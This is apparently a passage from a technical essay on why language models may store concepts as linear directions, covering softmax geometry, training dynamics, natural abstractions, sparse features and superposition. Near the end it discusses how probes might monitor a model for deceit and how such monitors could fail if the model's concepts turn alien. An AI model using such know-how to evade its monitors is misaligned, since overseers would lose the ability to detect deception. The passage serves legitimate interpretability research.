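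Outside that space, they can be very different. Suppose the open contexts have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The difference vectors (1.10, 0, 5) and (1.10, 0, −5) both give 1.10 in each context, but they point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.91. (The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.)

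The condition on the log-odds is also demanding. It holds if gender is statistically independent of every other concept, but in real text the odds of "he" against "she" differ after "the nurse said that" and "the admiral said that". For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove only that the difference vectors lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The condition even covers words that are very unlikely to come next. The model would have to keep "man" three times as likely as "woman" after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", although the prediction loss hardly depends on the ratio of two tiny probabilities. If the odds are even, the theorem doesn't establish a shared direction, because ln 1 is 0 and the projections of both difference vectors onto the space spanned by the open contexts are therefore zero.

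### What gradient descent adds

Jiang and colleagues accept that matching log-odds in every context is too strong an assumption. In their simulations, concepts became linear even when this assumption failed, so they looked for a second explanation in contexts that determine the concept's value.

Take one context that settles only that the next word is male, with vector M, and one that settles only that it is female, with vector F. Let v be the difference vector of some pair, such as g(king) − g(queen). After the male context, "queen" should have almost no chance compared with "king", so v · M should be large. After the female context, v · F should be far below zero. The part of the training loss that concerns this pair is roughly

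exp(−v · M) + exp(v · F).

This loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps making v longer. An earlier result about losses of this kind shows that the direction of v still converges to the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smaller of v · M and −v · F as large as possible for a vector of a given length. Every word pair has the same two contexts, so all the difference vectors converge to the same direction, and the cosine between any two of them approaches 1.

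For example, let M be (1, 1) and F be (1, −1), so that only the second entry depends on gender. Suppose the difference vectors of two word pairs start at opposite points, (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). Under gradient descent with very small steps, the second entry of both vectors grows while the first entry shrinks toward zero. By the time the second entries reach 1, the first entries are 0.19 and −0.19, and the cosine between the vectors has risen from −1 to 0.93.

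The proof assumes that M and F are fixed and point in different directions. It also covers only this part of the loss. Jiang and colleagues argue that this part dominates the direction of the difference vectors because near-zero probabilities need such large dot products. In a further theorem, they also train the context vectors, which start at equal length and at right angles to one another. M − F then lines up with the difference vectors of the word pairs, so the model writes gender into the last activation and reads it out along the same direction, which linear accessibility alone doesn't guarantee.

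Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analysed a more realistic loss, with any number of contexts, each followed by several possible tokens. The context vectors are again fixed. The analysis assumes that some set of output vectors reproduces the log-odds among the tokens that follow each context, and that some set separates those tokens from the ones that never do. Gradient descent then makes the logit differences converge to the true log-odds in one subspace, and makes the output vectors grow without limit along a maximum-margin direction in the perpendicular subspace. Both of Jiang and colleagues' mechanisms can therefore operate in the same model.

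However, a maximum-margin solution doesn't by itself give different word pairs a common direction. Jiang and colleagues get a common direction because all their pairs share the same two contexts. In real text, "king" and "queen" follow different contexts from "man" and "woman". Suppose an earlier layer writes gender as (1, 0) or (−1, 0) in texts about royalty, and as (0, 1) or (0, −1) in texts about ordinary people. The direction for "king" minus "queen" is then (1, 0), and for "man" minus "woman" it is (0, 1). These directions are at right angles, but the model can still predict all four words correctly.

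But "he" and "she" occur in both kinds of text. Their difference vector must have a positive dot product with both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its maximum-margin direction is (1, 1). A probe with those weights classifies gender correctly everywhere. So words that appear in many contexts can make a concept linearly accessible even if rarer word pairs have their own directions.

The simulations were more linear than the theorems require. Jiang and colleagues generated random dependencies among three to seven concepts and trained on every combination of settled and open concepts. The average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.997. The results stayed roughly linear when they left out some contexts, used fewer dimensions than concepts, or replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, a common variant. They also compared the final activations of LLaMA-2, a language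 model with 7 billion parameters, on French and Spanish versions of the same sentences. The average difference aligned better with the output-vector differences of similar translation concepts than with those of other concepts, although the cosines were well below those in the simulations.

### How much the output fixes

Angles between different concepts are harder to interpret than angles within one concept because, as with attention's query and key vectors, an invertible change of coordinates can change most angles while leaving every dot product at the output step the same. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, start from pairs of words that differ in a single concept and connect them to probing and steering. They measure angles with the causal inner product, chosen so that concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language,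 are at right angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a change of coordinates that places contexts and tokens in one shared space without affecting the model's predictions. In these coordinates, the vector that measures a concept and the vector that changes it point the same way. Lee and colleagues point out that later work weakened the evidence from right angles, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway, with a typical cosine of about 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions. Parallel difference vectors are stronger evidence, because parallel vectors stay parallel in any set of coordinates.

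Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that if two models give exactly the same next-token probabilities for every text, an invertible linear map connects the parts of their last activations that affect those probabilities, even if the models have different widths. Under further conditions, a linear property such as parallel difference vectors holds either in all models with the same probabilities or in none of them.

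Gradient descent still matters because training data don't determine every probability. Two models can fit the data equally well but assign different odds to "man" against "woman" in contexts where neither word occurs. Gradient descent influences those odds, and therefore whether the difference vectors are parallel.

The output step therefore also makes only the distinctions between possible next tokens linear. If a model has a plan for something it will write a paragraph later, and the plan has no simple effect on the next token, the last activation can encode the plan as a non-linear combination of log-odds or leave it out.

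### The gap between last and middle layers

All these theorems concern the last layer, because the softmax formula applies only there, yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the model. Lee and colleagues collect many examples. Probes and steering for sentiment work best in middle layers and get worse in later ones. The middle layers also work best for political perspective. In a 28-layer model, layer 15 gave the best results for six traits, including hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. Non-linear representations, however, turned up most often in the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

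*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarizes a partial explanation from Skean and colleagues. In their view, the final layers become too specialized for the training task, while the middle layers keep more general information. Lee and colleagues reply that this explains why middle layers are more useful, but not why they are more linear. We also can't extend the theorems by treating a middle activation as an early version of the final one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that intermediate activations may be misaligned with the output vectors, so researchers often learn a correction for each layer before applying the output step.

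The usual argument for linearity in middle layers is an informal one about efficiency. A neuron can pick out a linear feature from the residual stream in one step, whereas a non-linear code has to be decoded first. Lee and colleagues trace this argument to a 2023 suggestion by Tom Henighan and Olah that networks tend to retrieve information with little computation, and call it largely speculative.

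A single component needs very few neurons to decode a non-linear code. Two are enough to compute "A or B but not both", as ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A). In a model with 4,096-entry activations, each MLP might have 16,384 neurons, so these two would be about 0.01 per cent of one layer's neurons. A wide layer can decode thousands of such codes. Attention heads can't decode them, but a head that copies several dimensions of the residual stream intact also copies any non-linear code in those dimensions, and a later MLP can then decode it.

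### Many readers

The burden grows when many components need the same information. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a related result about linear readers that use the same information for different purposes. A system observes a hidden point with D coordinates only through noise and a non-linear transformation. It must give the correct probabilities for the answers to several yes/no questions, each about which side of a flat boundary the point is on. If there is some noise and the boundaries face in enough different directions to span the whole space, which requires at least D questions, the system's internal state must contain the best estimate of the point. If each answer is also computed as a weighted sum of the activations followed by an S-shaped function, a linear probe can closely approximate that estimate.

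With D = 2, the questions might be whether x₁ + x₂ is positive and whether x₁ − x₂ is positive. The system should be more confident the further its estimate lies from a boundary, so we can infer a distance from each probability. Suppose the two weighted sums of the activation are 3 and 1 in suitable units. Then x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ − x₂ = 1, so the estimate is (2, 1). Although neither question was about x₁ alone, x₁ is half the total of the two weighted sums, so it is also a weighted sum of the activation. Noise matters because without it every probability would be 0 or 1, regardless of distance.

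Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, had found the same pattern in experiments. They encoded five variables in a tangled form, with only about 4 per cent of units active for any one input, and trained networks to answer random yes/no questions about the variables. With one question, the activations collapsed onto a line that encoded little besides the answer. With two, a linear code for the variables began to form. Once there were at least as many questions as variables, the code was linear enough that a readout trained on half of a variable's range also worked on the other half.

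If this carries over to language models, information that many components read in many contexts should end up in a shared linear form. The language of a text is a likely example, since it affects almost every word. Information that only one narrow circuit uses, such as an intermediate result in a calculation, should face much less pressure to become linear. As in the networks with a single question, the circuit may need to put only its final answer in linear form. The theorem also requires each reader to compute a weighted sum and then apply a simple function. A single neuron does this but a whole MLP doesn't, so the theorem wouldn't apply if many MLPs each decoded the information separately.

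This might also explain part of the gap between the last layer and the middle layers. A feature has no direction until some layer computes it, and the number of layers left to read it falls with every layer after that. In a 28-layer model, thirteen layers remain after layer 15, but only the output step remains after layer 28, and it uses only distinctions between next tokens. We would therefore expect general features to be most clearly linear somewhere between the first and last layers. Researchers could test this conjecture by counting the later components that rely on a feature and comparing that count with how well a linear probe reads the feature.

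The need to generalize may also favor linear representations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) considers linear readouts for k yes/no concepts, trained by gradient descent with the usual loss. If each concept adds its own vector to the activation, and the vectors of different concepts are at right angles, then training on a suitable set of k + 1 combinations is enough to learn readouts that work for all 2ᵏ. For ten concepts, that is 11 of the 1,024 combinations. The paper also proves that these readouts can generalize reliably only if the representation has this structure. A model that decodes its features non-linearly could still generalize without it.

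### More training, depth and width

Jiang and colleagues' theorem describes the limit of unlimited training, which gradient descent can approach very slowly. Gradient descent changes a difference vector only within the space that M and F span. Any component outside that space is left over from the starting value, and the vectors line up only because the gender component eventually outgrows it. In the example with M = (1, 1) and F = (1, −1), suppose each difference vector starts with only a leftover component of length 1, and the two leftovers are at right angles. After training time t, the gender component of each vector has length ln(2t + 1). The cosine between the vectors reaches 0.9 at t ≈ 10, 0.99 at t ≈ 10,000 and 0.999 at t ≈ 27 trillion. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all weights, would remove the leftovers much sooner.

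More training can make a concept's representation less linear. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved exactly for the training dynamics of a small linear network whose output weights are always optimal. The data contain two concepts, shape and colour. Yang and colleagues measured the cosine, α, between the direction from circle to square among red objects and the corresponding direction among blue objects.

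This cosine matters for monitoring because it determines how well a probe trained in one context works in another. Suppose squares and circles are four standard deviations apart among blue objects. By their approximation, a probe trained only on red objects misclassifies about 2 per cent of blue ones if α is 1, and about 12 per cent if α is 0.6.

At the end of training, the cosine is

α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ)).

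Here νₓ and νᵧ are the strength of the exclusive-or of shape and colour divided by the strength of shape, for the inputs and the training targets respectively. If either is zero, α ends at 1, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues. If both are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. When νₓνᵧ is below 1 and α starts below its final value, α rises past that value and then falls back. With very small starting weights, α comes close to 1 and stays there for a long time, so a training run of ordinary length might stop before the decline. Yang and colleagues expect νᵧ to matter in next-token prediction, where the targets are samples of varied text instead of clean labels.

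A study described in the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) probed a language model at intermediate stages of training and found that concepts related to trustworthiness were linearly separable early in pretraining. More training may therefore do little to make such concepts more linearly separable.

In Yang and colleagues' linear networks, α in the last hidden layer rises with depth if the targets are more linear than the inputs. If α is 0 in the inputs and 0.8 in the targets, it ends at 0.5 in a network with one hidden layer and at 0.76 in a network with nine. Small image networks showed the same trend. But Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, two common kinds of non-linear function can't increase a positive α and generally reduce it. With ReLU, clean targets no longer guarantee that α ends at 1, and for some inputs it approaches −1, so the direction for "square"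 reverses between red and blue.

They found a small effect of this kind in Google's Gemma 4 E2B. When they removed the non-linear function from the MLP just before the activations they measured, α rose for all 18 translation concepts they tested, such as English to Spanish. Probes worked at least as well on new examples for 17 of the 18, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

These results give no reason to expect greater width to strengthen the pressure toward linear representations. At the last layer, Marconato and colleagues' theorem applies to models of different widths, so width matters there only if it changes what the model predicts. In the middle layers, a wider model has more room to give each feature its own direction, but it also has more neurons to decode features that lack their own direction.

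## Natural abstractions and the structure of data

Other arguments start from the world the network learns about, rather than from its design and training. The best known is alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world's structure makes some summaries so useful that many different learners will find and use them. The standard example is temperature, which condenses the motion of trillions of gas molecules into one number that is almost all one needs to predict how the gas will affect things far away. If the hypothesis is right, any sufficiently capable model of the physical world will have a concept of temperature, whatever its design.

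### What natural latents guarantee

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalizes part of this idea as a theorem. Two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

A latent is natural if it meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. It mediates between two observations X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know its value, so that it accounts for everything they have in common. For example, a die's unknown bias mediates between two batches of its rolls. A latent is redundant if either observation alone is enough to determine it. A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, since we can determine it from any patch.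 The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is natural over two distant chunks of the gas, because we can determine it from either chunk and, once we know it, the details of one chunk don't help us predict those of the other.

Both learners' latents must mediate between X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent is then guaranteed to determine Alice's if and only if hers is also redundant, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. Redundancy is sufficient because any information X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's mediating latent, and a redundant latent is part of that shared information. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function of each.

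Exact natural latents are rare because they exist only when X₁ and X₂ both determine some quantity exactly and are independent given its value. But the theorem tolerates small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the majority side differs between the two batches in only about 2 per cent of cases. The majority side is therefore almost redundant, and anyone who knows the bias can almost always predict it.

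### A concept without a format

The theorem is about information and doesn't limit how complicated the function from Bob's latent to Alice's can be. This is a problem for using it to predict linear representations.

Suppose Bob takes the option in the proof and tracks the velocity of every molecule in the first chunk of gas. Temperature is a function of this latent, as the theorem requires, because it is proportional to the average squared velocity. But no linear probe on the velocities can tell hot gas from cold. Such a probe adds a constant c to a weighted sum s of the velocities and flags the gas as hot if the result is positive. Reversing every velocity changes s to −s but leaves the temperature the same. The probe must therefore flag both a hot gas and its reversal, so s + c and −s + c must both be positive, which is possible only if c is positive. It must also leave a cold gas and its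 reversal unflagged, which is possible only if c is zero or negative.

Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, it only predicts which concepts a capable model will have. Predicting that the model will store them as directions requires a further assumption about how the model represents concepts.

### Convergence between models

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world, despite differences in architecture, training data or modality (such as text and images). If this convergence included the geometry of the representations, a concept represented linearly in one capable model would be represented linearly in the others.

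Two models' activations can differ in their number of entries, and those entries have no common meaning, so researchers give both models the same inputs and compare relations among the resulting activations, such as which texts are each text's nearest neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when similarity is measured by nearest neighbours. It also finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

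In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that greater model width or depth can raise similarity scores by itself. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores the same models get when the pairing of inputs is shuffled. After the correction, most of the convergence on global measures disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs are neighbours, even across modalities, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that this contrast is hard to interpret because the measures differ both in scale and in what they compare.

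If two models agree on which texts are nearest neighbours, that is only weak evidence that they share a linear format. Take 100 texts that differ only in their date. Suppose one model places them in date order along a straight line, and another places them in the same order along a flat spiral with two turns, with the earlier texts on the inner turn and the later ones on the outer turn. If the points are closer together along the spiral than the turns are to each other, every text has the same nearest neighbours in both models. However, a linear probe can separate the earlier group from the later group only in the first model, because in the second the outer turn surrounds the inner one.

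We could instead test whether a linear map connects the two models' activations. But Yao and colleagues, citing a result by Kornblith and colleagues, point out that this test is nearly uninformative when the models have at least as many dimensions as there are sample inputs. An exact linear map then almost always exists, for the same reason that a probe can fit random labels.

The theorem from Marconato and colleagues avoids this problem because it covers every possible text. Unlike natural latents, it can show that a concept represented linearly in one model is also represented linearly in another. But it assumes that the concept is linear in the first model and that the two models make exactly the same predictions. A more capable model makes different predictions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a linear format will persist as capability increases.

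### Atomic features

Sparsity might also determine which directions represent the features. Without it, other sets of directions can always describe the same activations. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) describe the activations (3, 0) and (0, 2) with one feature each. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) also work, since (3, 0) is 1.5 times the first plus 1.5 times the second. But each activation then needs two features, so sparsity favors the first pair.

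*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a general version of this. It assumes that features are linearly represented, that their strengths are never negative, and that at most K of the M features are active on any input. It also assumes that different sparse combinations give clearly different activations, and that the inputs include a rich variety of every combination of K features. The list of feature directions is then unique, in that no other list of M directions describes every activation exactly with at most K features at a time. No list of any length can do this with fewer than K features at a time, and a list of fewer than M directions needs at least 2K on some inputs.

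They illustrate this with someone who always sees trees beside sidewalks and saves effort by inventing the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree in a field, this person must also invent "nosidewalk" and use both words. The vocabulary is then as large as one with "tree" and "sidewalk", but describing a lone tree takes two words instead of one.

Peng and colleagues stress that the theorem is conditional. It proves that a sparse linear description is unique if it exists, but does not show that one exists. They note that uniqueness could count against the linear representation hypothesis, because researchers who look for such descriptions keep finding different ones. Researchers usually look with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random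 starting point learn different features, and larger ones often split a broad feature into narrower ones.

Peng and colleagues explain much of this variation with a second theorem. If the features exist, a dictionary that is too small for all of them still recovers the most common ones, and larger dictionaries recover more. A feature is guaranteed to be recovered if its frequency is more than some constant times the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. This guarantee is weak. For example, if the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed grows as the square root of the dictionary's size, so quadrupling the size only doubles that number. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

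Peng and colleagues tested the resulting predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on vectors from 90 million texts.

- Features found by a small dictionary should persist in larger ones. Of the directions in dictionaries of size 4,096, 72.6 per cent in Google's Gemini embedding model and 69.4 per cent in Nvidia's Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. A match meant a cosine of at least 0.7, far above what random directions would give.
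- Dictionaries trained on different data should share features. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched, compared with at most 15 per cent for principal component analysis, an older method that finds directions without requiring sparsity.
- Broad features that split should return in large enough dictionaries. A feature for texts beginning with "a" broke up into "ab", "ap" and so on, and then reappeared. However, the break-up vanished when the smaller dictionaries could use more features per text, so an overly tight limit on sparsity may have caused it.

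The first two results are hard to explain if the dictionaries are arbitrary. But they don't directly test the main assumption, because a dictionary always describes an activation as a sum and leaves whatever doesn't fit in the reconstruction error. Stable features therefore show that part of the activation is linear, but not how large that part is. Embedding models are also a favourable case, because users compare their outputs with dot products, which are a linear readout. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

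They also suggest how the theorem could support the Platonic hypothesis. Different models might share the same features, z, but represent them along different directions. Larger models would then learn more of a shared set of "platonic atoms". This would account for both the concepts that models learn and their linear format. In the largest dictionaries for the two embedding models, about 11,000 features (8 per cent) matched when the threshold for correlation between their activations across texts was 0.7, and about 27,000 (21 per cent) matched at 0.5. The matches include specific subjects such as mechanical bearings and trigonometric half-angle identities. Most features had no counterpart.

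The recovery condition is hard to meet for rare features, since a feature that occurs in one text in a million is guaranteed to be recovered only if everything left out of the dictionary is rarer still. Researchers can get around this by training the dictionary on texts in which the feature is common, because only the feature's frequency in the dictionary's training data matters. They must then make sure the feature doesn't always occur with another one, since no dictionary could separate the two.

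### From word statistics to geometry

A more direct approach is to derive the geometry from the text, without considering what learners have in common. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) do this for word embeddings, which are trained only on how often pairs of words appear near each other.

Let r be the number of times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. The relevant statistic is

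M = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1),

which is 0 when the words co-occur at the chance rate, 1 when r is 3, and −1 when r is 1/3. Suppose we put the values of M for all pairs of words in a table. The table's eigenvectors are patterns across the vocabulary that together reproduce it, and each pattern's eigenvalue measures how much it contributes. An embedding with d dimensions keeps the d strongest patterns and gives each word one coordinate per pattern. With enough dimensions, and no negative eigenvalues, the dot product of any two words' vectors equals their value of M.

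The shape of the embedding then follows from the table. For example, if M has one word for each season, and is 1 for a word with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite seasons, then the vectors (1, 0) for winter, (0, 1) for spring, (−1, 0) for summer and (0, −1) for autumn reproduce every entry and lie on a circle. The circle arises because M depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry and prove that, for any evenly spaced cycle, it makes the coordinates sines and cosines of the position in the cycle. For historical years, which don't wrap around, they derive an open, rippled curve, and for places the main patterns vary slowly across the map. The predictions closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of large language models.

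These shapes are curved, but a linear probe can still read many positions from them. The coordinates are waves of different frequencies, and a sum of enough waves approximates a straight line. If a probe uses the n strongest directions, its squared error falls at least as fast as 1/n for a position in time and 1/√n for a position on a map. Halving this bound therefore takes about twice as many directions for dates and four times as many for places.

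Yes/no attributes produce straight directions. Suppose the entry of M for two words is the sum of a gender term and a royalty term, each 0.5 if the words match on that attribute and −0.5 if they don't. Up to a common scale, "king" is then (1, 1), "queen" (−1, 1), "man" (1, −1) and "woman" (−1, −1), so king − man + woman is exactly queen. Karkada and colleagues credit Korchinski and others with showing earlier that analogies arise this way when attributes that are only weakly correlated drive co-occurrence.

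A hierarchy of concepts produces some directions that separate broad categories and others that separate the concepts within each category. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, confirmed that words co-occur more when they are closer together in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. Suppose the co-occurrence matrix M has entries of 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for "bird" with "fish" and for "flower" with "tree", and 0.1 for any animal with any plant. The strongest pattern, with eigenvalue 1.7, is common to all four words. The next, at 1.3, separates animals from plants. Two patterns at 0.5 separate bird from fish and flower from tree. A two-dimensional embedding built from the two strongest patterns gives "bird" and "fish" the same vector. Adding the other two patterns,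 for four dimensions in total, separates both pairs.

Nava and Wyart prove that this order from coarse to fine holds for symmetric trees in general, and they found the same pattern in the output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B. By the same logic, greater width makes more concepts linear. For example, a narrow model might have a direction for false statements in general, while a wider one also has directions that separate fiction, error and deceit.

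### What this implies for rare concepts

Karkada and colleagues deleted all 144 month-month entries from a co-occurrence table for 25,000 words and built a 1,000-dimensional embedding from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words vary with the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December", and "beach" near "August". The eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of words that follow it, so deleting the month-month entries has little effect. Number words such as "one" and "seventeen", which aren't seasonal, did not restore the circle.

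The same mechanism suggests when a concept will fail to get a direction, though this goes beyond what Karkada and colleagues prove. Suppose a concept divides N words into two equal groups, raising M by 0.1 for pairs of words in the same group and lowering it by 0.1 for pairs in different groups. The resulting pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.1N. Independent random errors of typical size σ in a table of V words produce spurious patterns with eigenvalues up to about 2σ√V, which is about 32 when σ is 0.1 and V is 25,000. A concept that affects 1,000 words has an eigenvalue of 100, well above that level, while one that affects ten words has an eigenvalue of 1 and can't be distinguished from the errors.

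More data lowers the noise. If we expect two words to co-occur n times by chance, the random error in M is about 1/√n, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to about 100 co-occurrences. With 100 times as much text, σ falls to 0.01 and the noise limit to 3.2. A concept that affects 50 words, with an eigenvalue of 5, can now be distinguished from the noise. We should therefore expect relations, such as the one between countries and their capitals, to become linear as they become frequent in the training data.

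Whether word statistics give a concept a linear direction depends on how many words the concept affects, as well as how often people mention it. Few sentences are about the season, but it affects the use of many words, whereas some concepts affect only a handful of technical terms. Deception as a topic affects a large vocabulary, from "alibi" to "betray", so word statistics should give it a direction. They provide much less reason to expect a direction for a fact about the model's own situation that the training text rarely mentions.

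A language model may have a direction for a feature even when word statistics lack the matching pattern, since later layers can compute the feature and write it to the residual stream. The theory is weakest here because it describes fixed word vectors, while language models adapt their representations to context. Karkada and colleagues show that the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. They also cite evidence that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones. If so, the theory explains what models learn early better than what a much more capable model adds.

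It also offers a rival explanation for convergence. Models trained on similar text might represent concepts with a similar geometry because the text has similar word statistics, whether or not those concepts are natural abstractions. If so, a model trained mostly by trial and error in simulated environments could develop a different geometry.

### Alien concepts

All these arguments would matter less for safety if capable models stopped using human concepts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who prominently argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, wrote in 2022 that an AI's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, guessed that this was their main disagreement. Wentworth argued that if natural abstraction fails badly, no one can reliably translate human concepts into an AI's terms, and interpretability can find at best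 weak correlations that won't generalize. He gave Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right about this.

Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate. He expected noticeable overlap for purely predictive concepts about the natural world, such as electrons, less for concepts about possible actions, and the least for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. An example is "easy to understand", since an AI may have nothing like effort. He also considered human values and corrigibility (roughly, a willingness to accept correction) heavily reflective. Wentworth later agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do, but thought it might still need the human version to predict humans. Another commenter made the same point about values, and a third noted that an AI with no access to human concepts would be bad at manipulating people.

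The commenters' point suggests that a model needs some representation of what people will believe in order to deceive them. But a model can represent a concept just to predict people, and the representation would reveal the model's intent only if the model used it to choose its own actions.

Another objection to the hypothesis, from a comment on the post, is that a powerful AI will aim for much lower prediction error than humans achieve, and perhaps every world-model that accurate is very different from ours. The natural latents theorem can't rule this out, because it assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. It still applies to any observations on which their predictions agree. For example, a learner that predicts individual molecules better than we do may agree with us about the large-scale behaviour of a gas, and its latents would then have to determine the temperature.

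Chris Olah has conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand, but that somewhat stronger ones rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones. Under this conjecture, concepts become clear again near human level and increasingly alien beyond it. If this is right, success in understanding today's models is poor evidence that we will understand much stronger ones.

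People also disagree about where current models are on that curve. One commenter on Wentworth's post took the dictionaries of features that Anthropic and OpenAI had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 as strong evidence for human-like concepts. The lead researcher on the GPT-4 study replied that most features lack a simple explanation that predicts when they are active. One neuron in GPT-2 seemed to respond to "stop", but it ignored most uses of the word and responded to phrases such as "don't stop" and "won't stop".

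Olah's curve is about whether people can understand a concept, which is separate from whether the concept has a direction. A model might store a feature that no human language has a word for along a single direction because many later layers read it. The arguments from the residual stream and from linear readout apply to such a feature as much as to "French". Temperature is a familiar concept, but a linear probe can't find it in a list of molecular velocities.

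Lacking a word for a feature mainly makes it harder to label examples of it. Researchers can't sort texts by a feature they can't describe, but they might still label a model's runs by their consequences, such as whether the model later did something harmful, and train a probe on those labels. A sparse dictionary needs no labels, so it could include the feature even if no one knows what it means.

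The harder case is when the model replaces a human concept with several alien ones. Suppose the model stores two features, P and Q, each either 0 or 1, along separate directions, and neither matches deceit. If deceit is present exactly when both features are, a probe for P + Q with a cut-off at 1.5 detects it. If deceit is present when exactly one of them is (their exclusive-or), no linear probe on those two directions can detect it. Whether a monitor still works after the model's concepts change therefore depends on how the old concept is built from the new ones, which neither the natural latents theorem nor the uniqueness of atomic features determines.

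## Superposition and the limits of capacity

The arguments so far give reasons for features to have directions, but a model may have more features than dimensions. A space of d dimensions contains only d directions at right angles to one another, and d is usually in the thousands. Models appear to use far more features than that. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, note that Anthropic researchers found about twelve million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher. If all these features are linear, their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

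### Sharing dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied overlapping directions with a small network that compresses a list of m feature strengths, z, into d numbers and then tries to restore the list. Its output is

ReLU(WᵀWz + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so Wz is the activation. Wᵀ, the transpose of W, reads each feature along its own direction. The constants b shift these readings, and ReLU sets any negative results to 0. When features are often present, training tends to give some of them a dimension each and drop the rest. When features are rare, it represents more than d of them by giving them overlapping directions.

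Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain why a network might store two features in a single entry. Each feature, z₁ or z₂, is either 0 or 1, and the entry is h = z₁ − z₂. The network recovers z₁ as ReLU(h) and z₂ as ReLU(−h). Both values are right unless both features are present, when h is 0 and the network misses both. If each feature is present on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other, the network makes two errors on one input in 10,000, for an average squared error of 0.0002. Storing the first feature and ignoring the second would give an average squared error of 0.01, fifty times as large.

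Elhage and colleagues also found more elaborate arrangements, such as three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane. If one of them is present with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the two erroneous readings to 0. But if all three are equally strong, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when none is present. No decoder can tell these two cases apart, so superposition works only if such combinations are rare.

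Superposition distributes information, but the activation is still a sum of feature directions, so superposition doesn't break the linear representation hypothesis by itself. How linearly accessible a feature is depends on the amount of interference. In the one-entry example, Shi and colleagues show that the best weighted sum accounts for only half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are. A probe that only classifies a feature as present or absent does much better. With a cut-off at h = 0.5, it classifies the first feature correctly unless both features are present, which happens on one input in 10,000.

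The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows very quickly with width. A calculation that Garg and colleagues use for random directions implies that 4,096 dimensions have room for at least 28,000 directions if every pair must have a cosine below 0.1. Doubling the width squares this minimum, to about 780 million for 8,192 dimensions, so models are unlikely to run out of directions. The number of features that can be active at once is the tighter constraint.

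### The cost of reading with weighted sums

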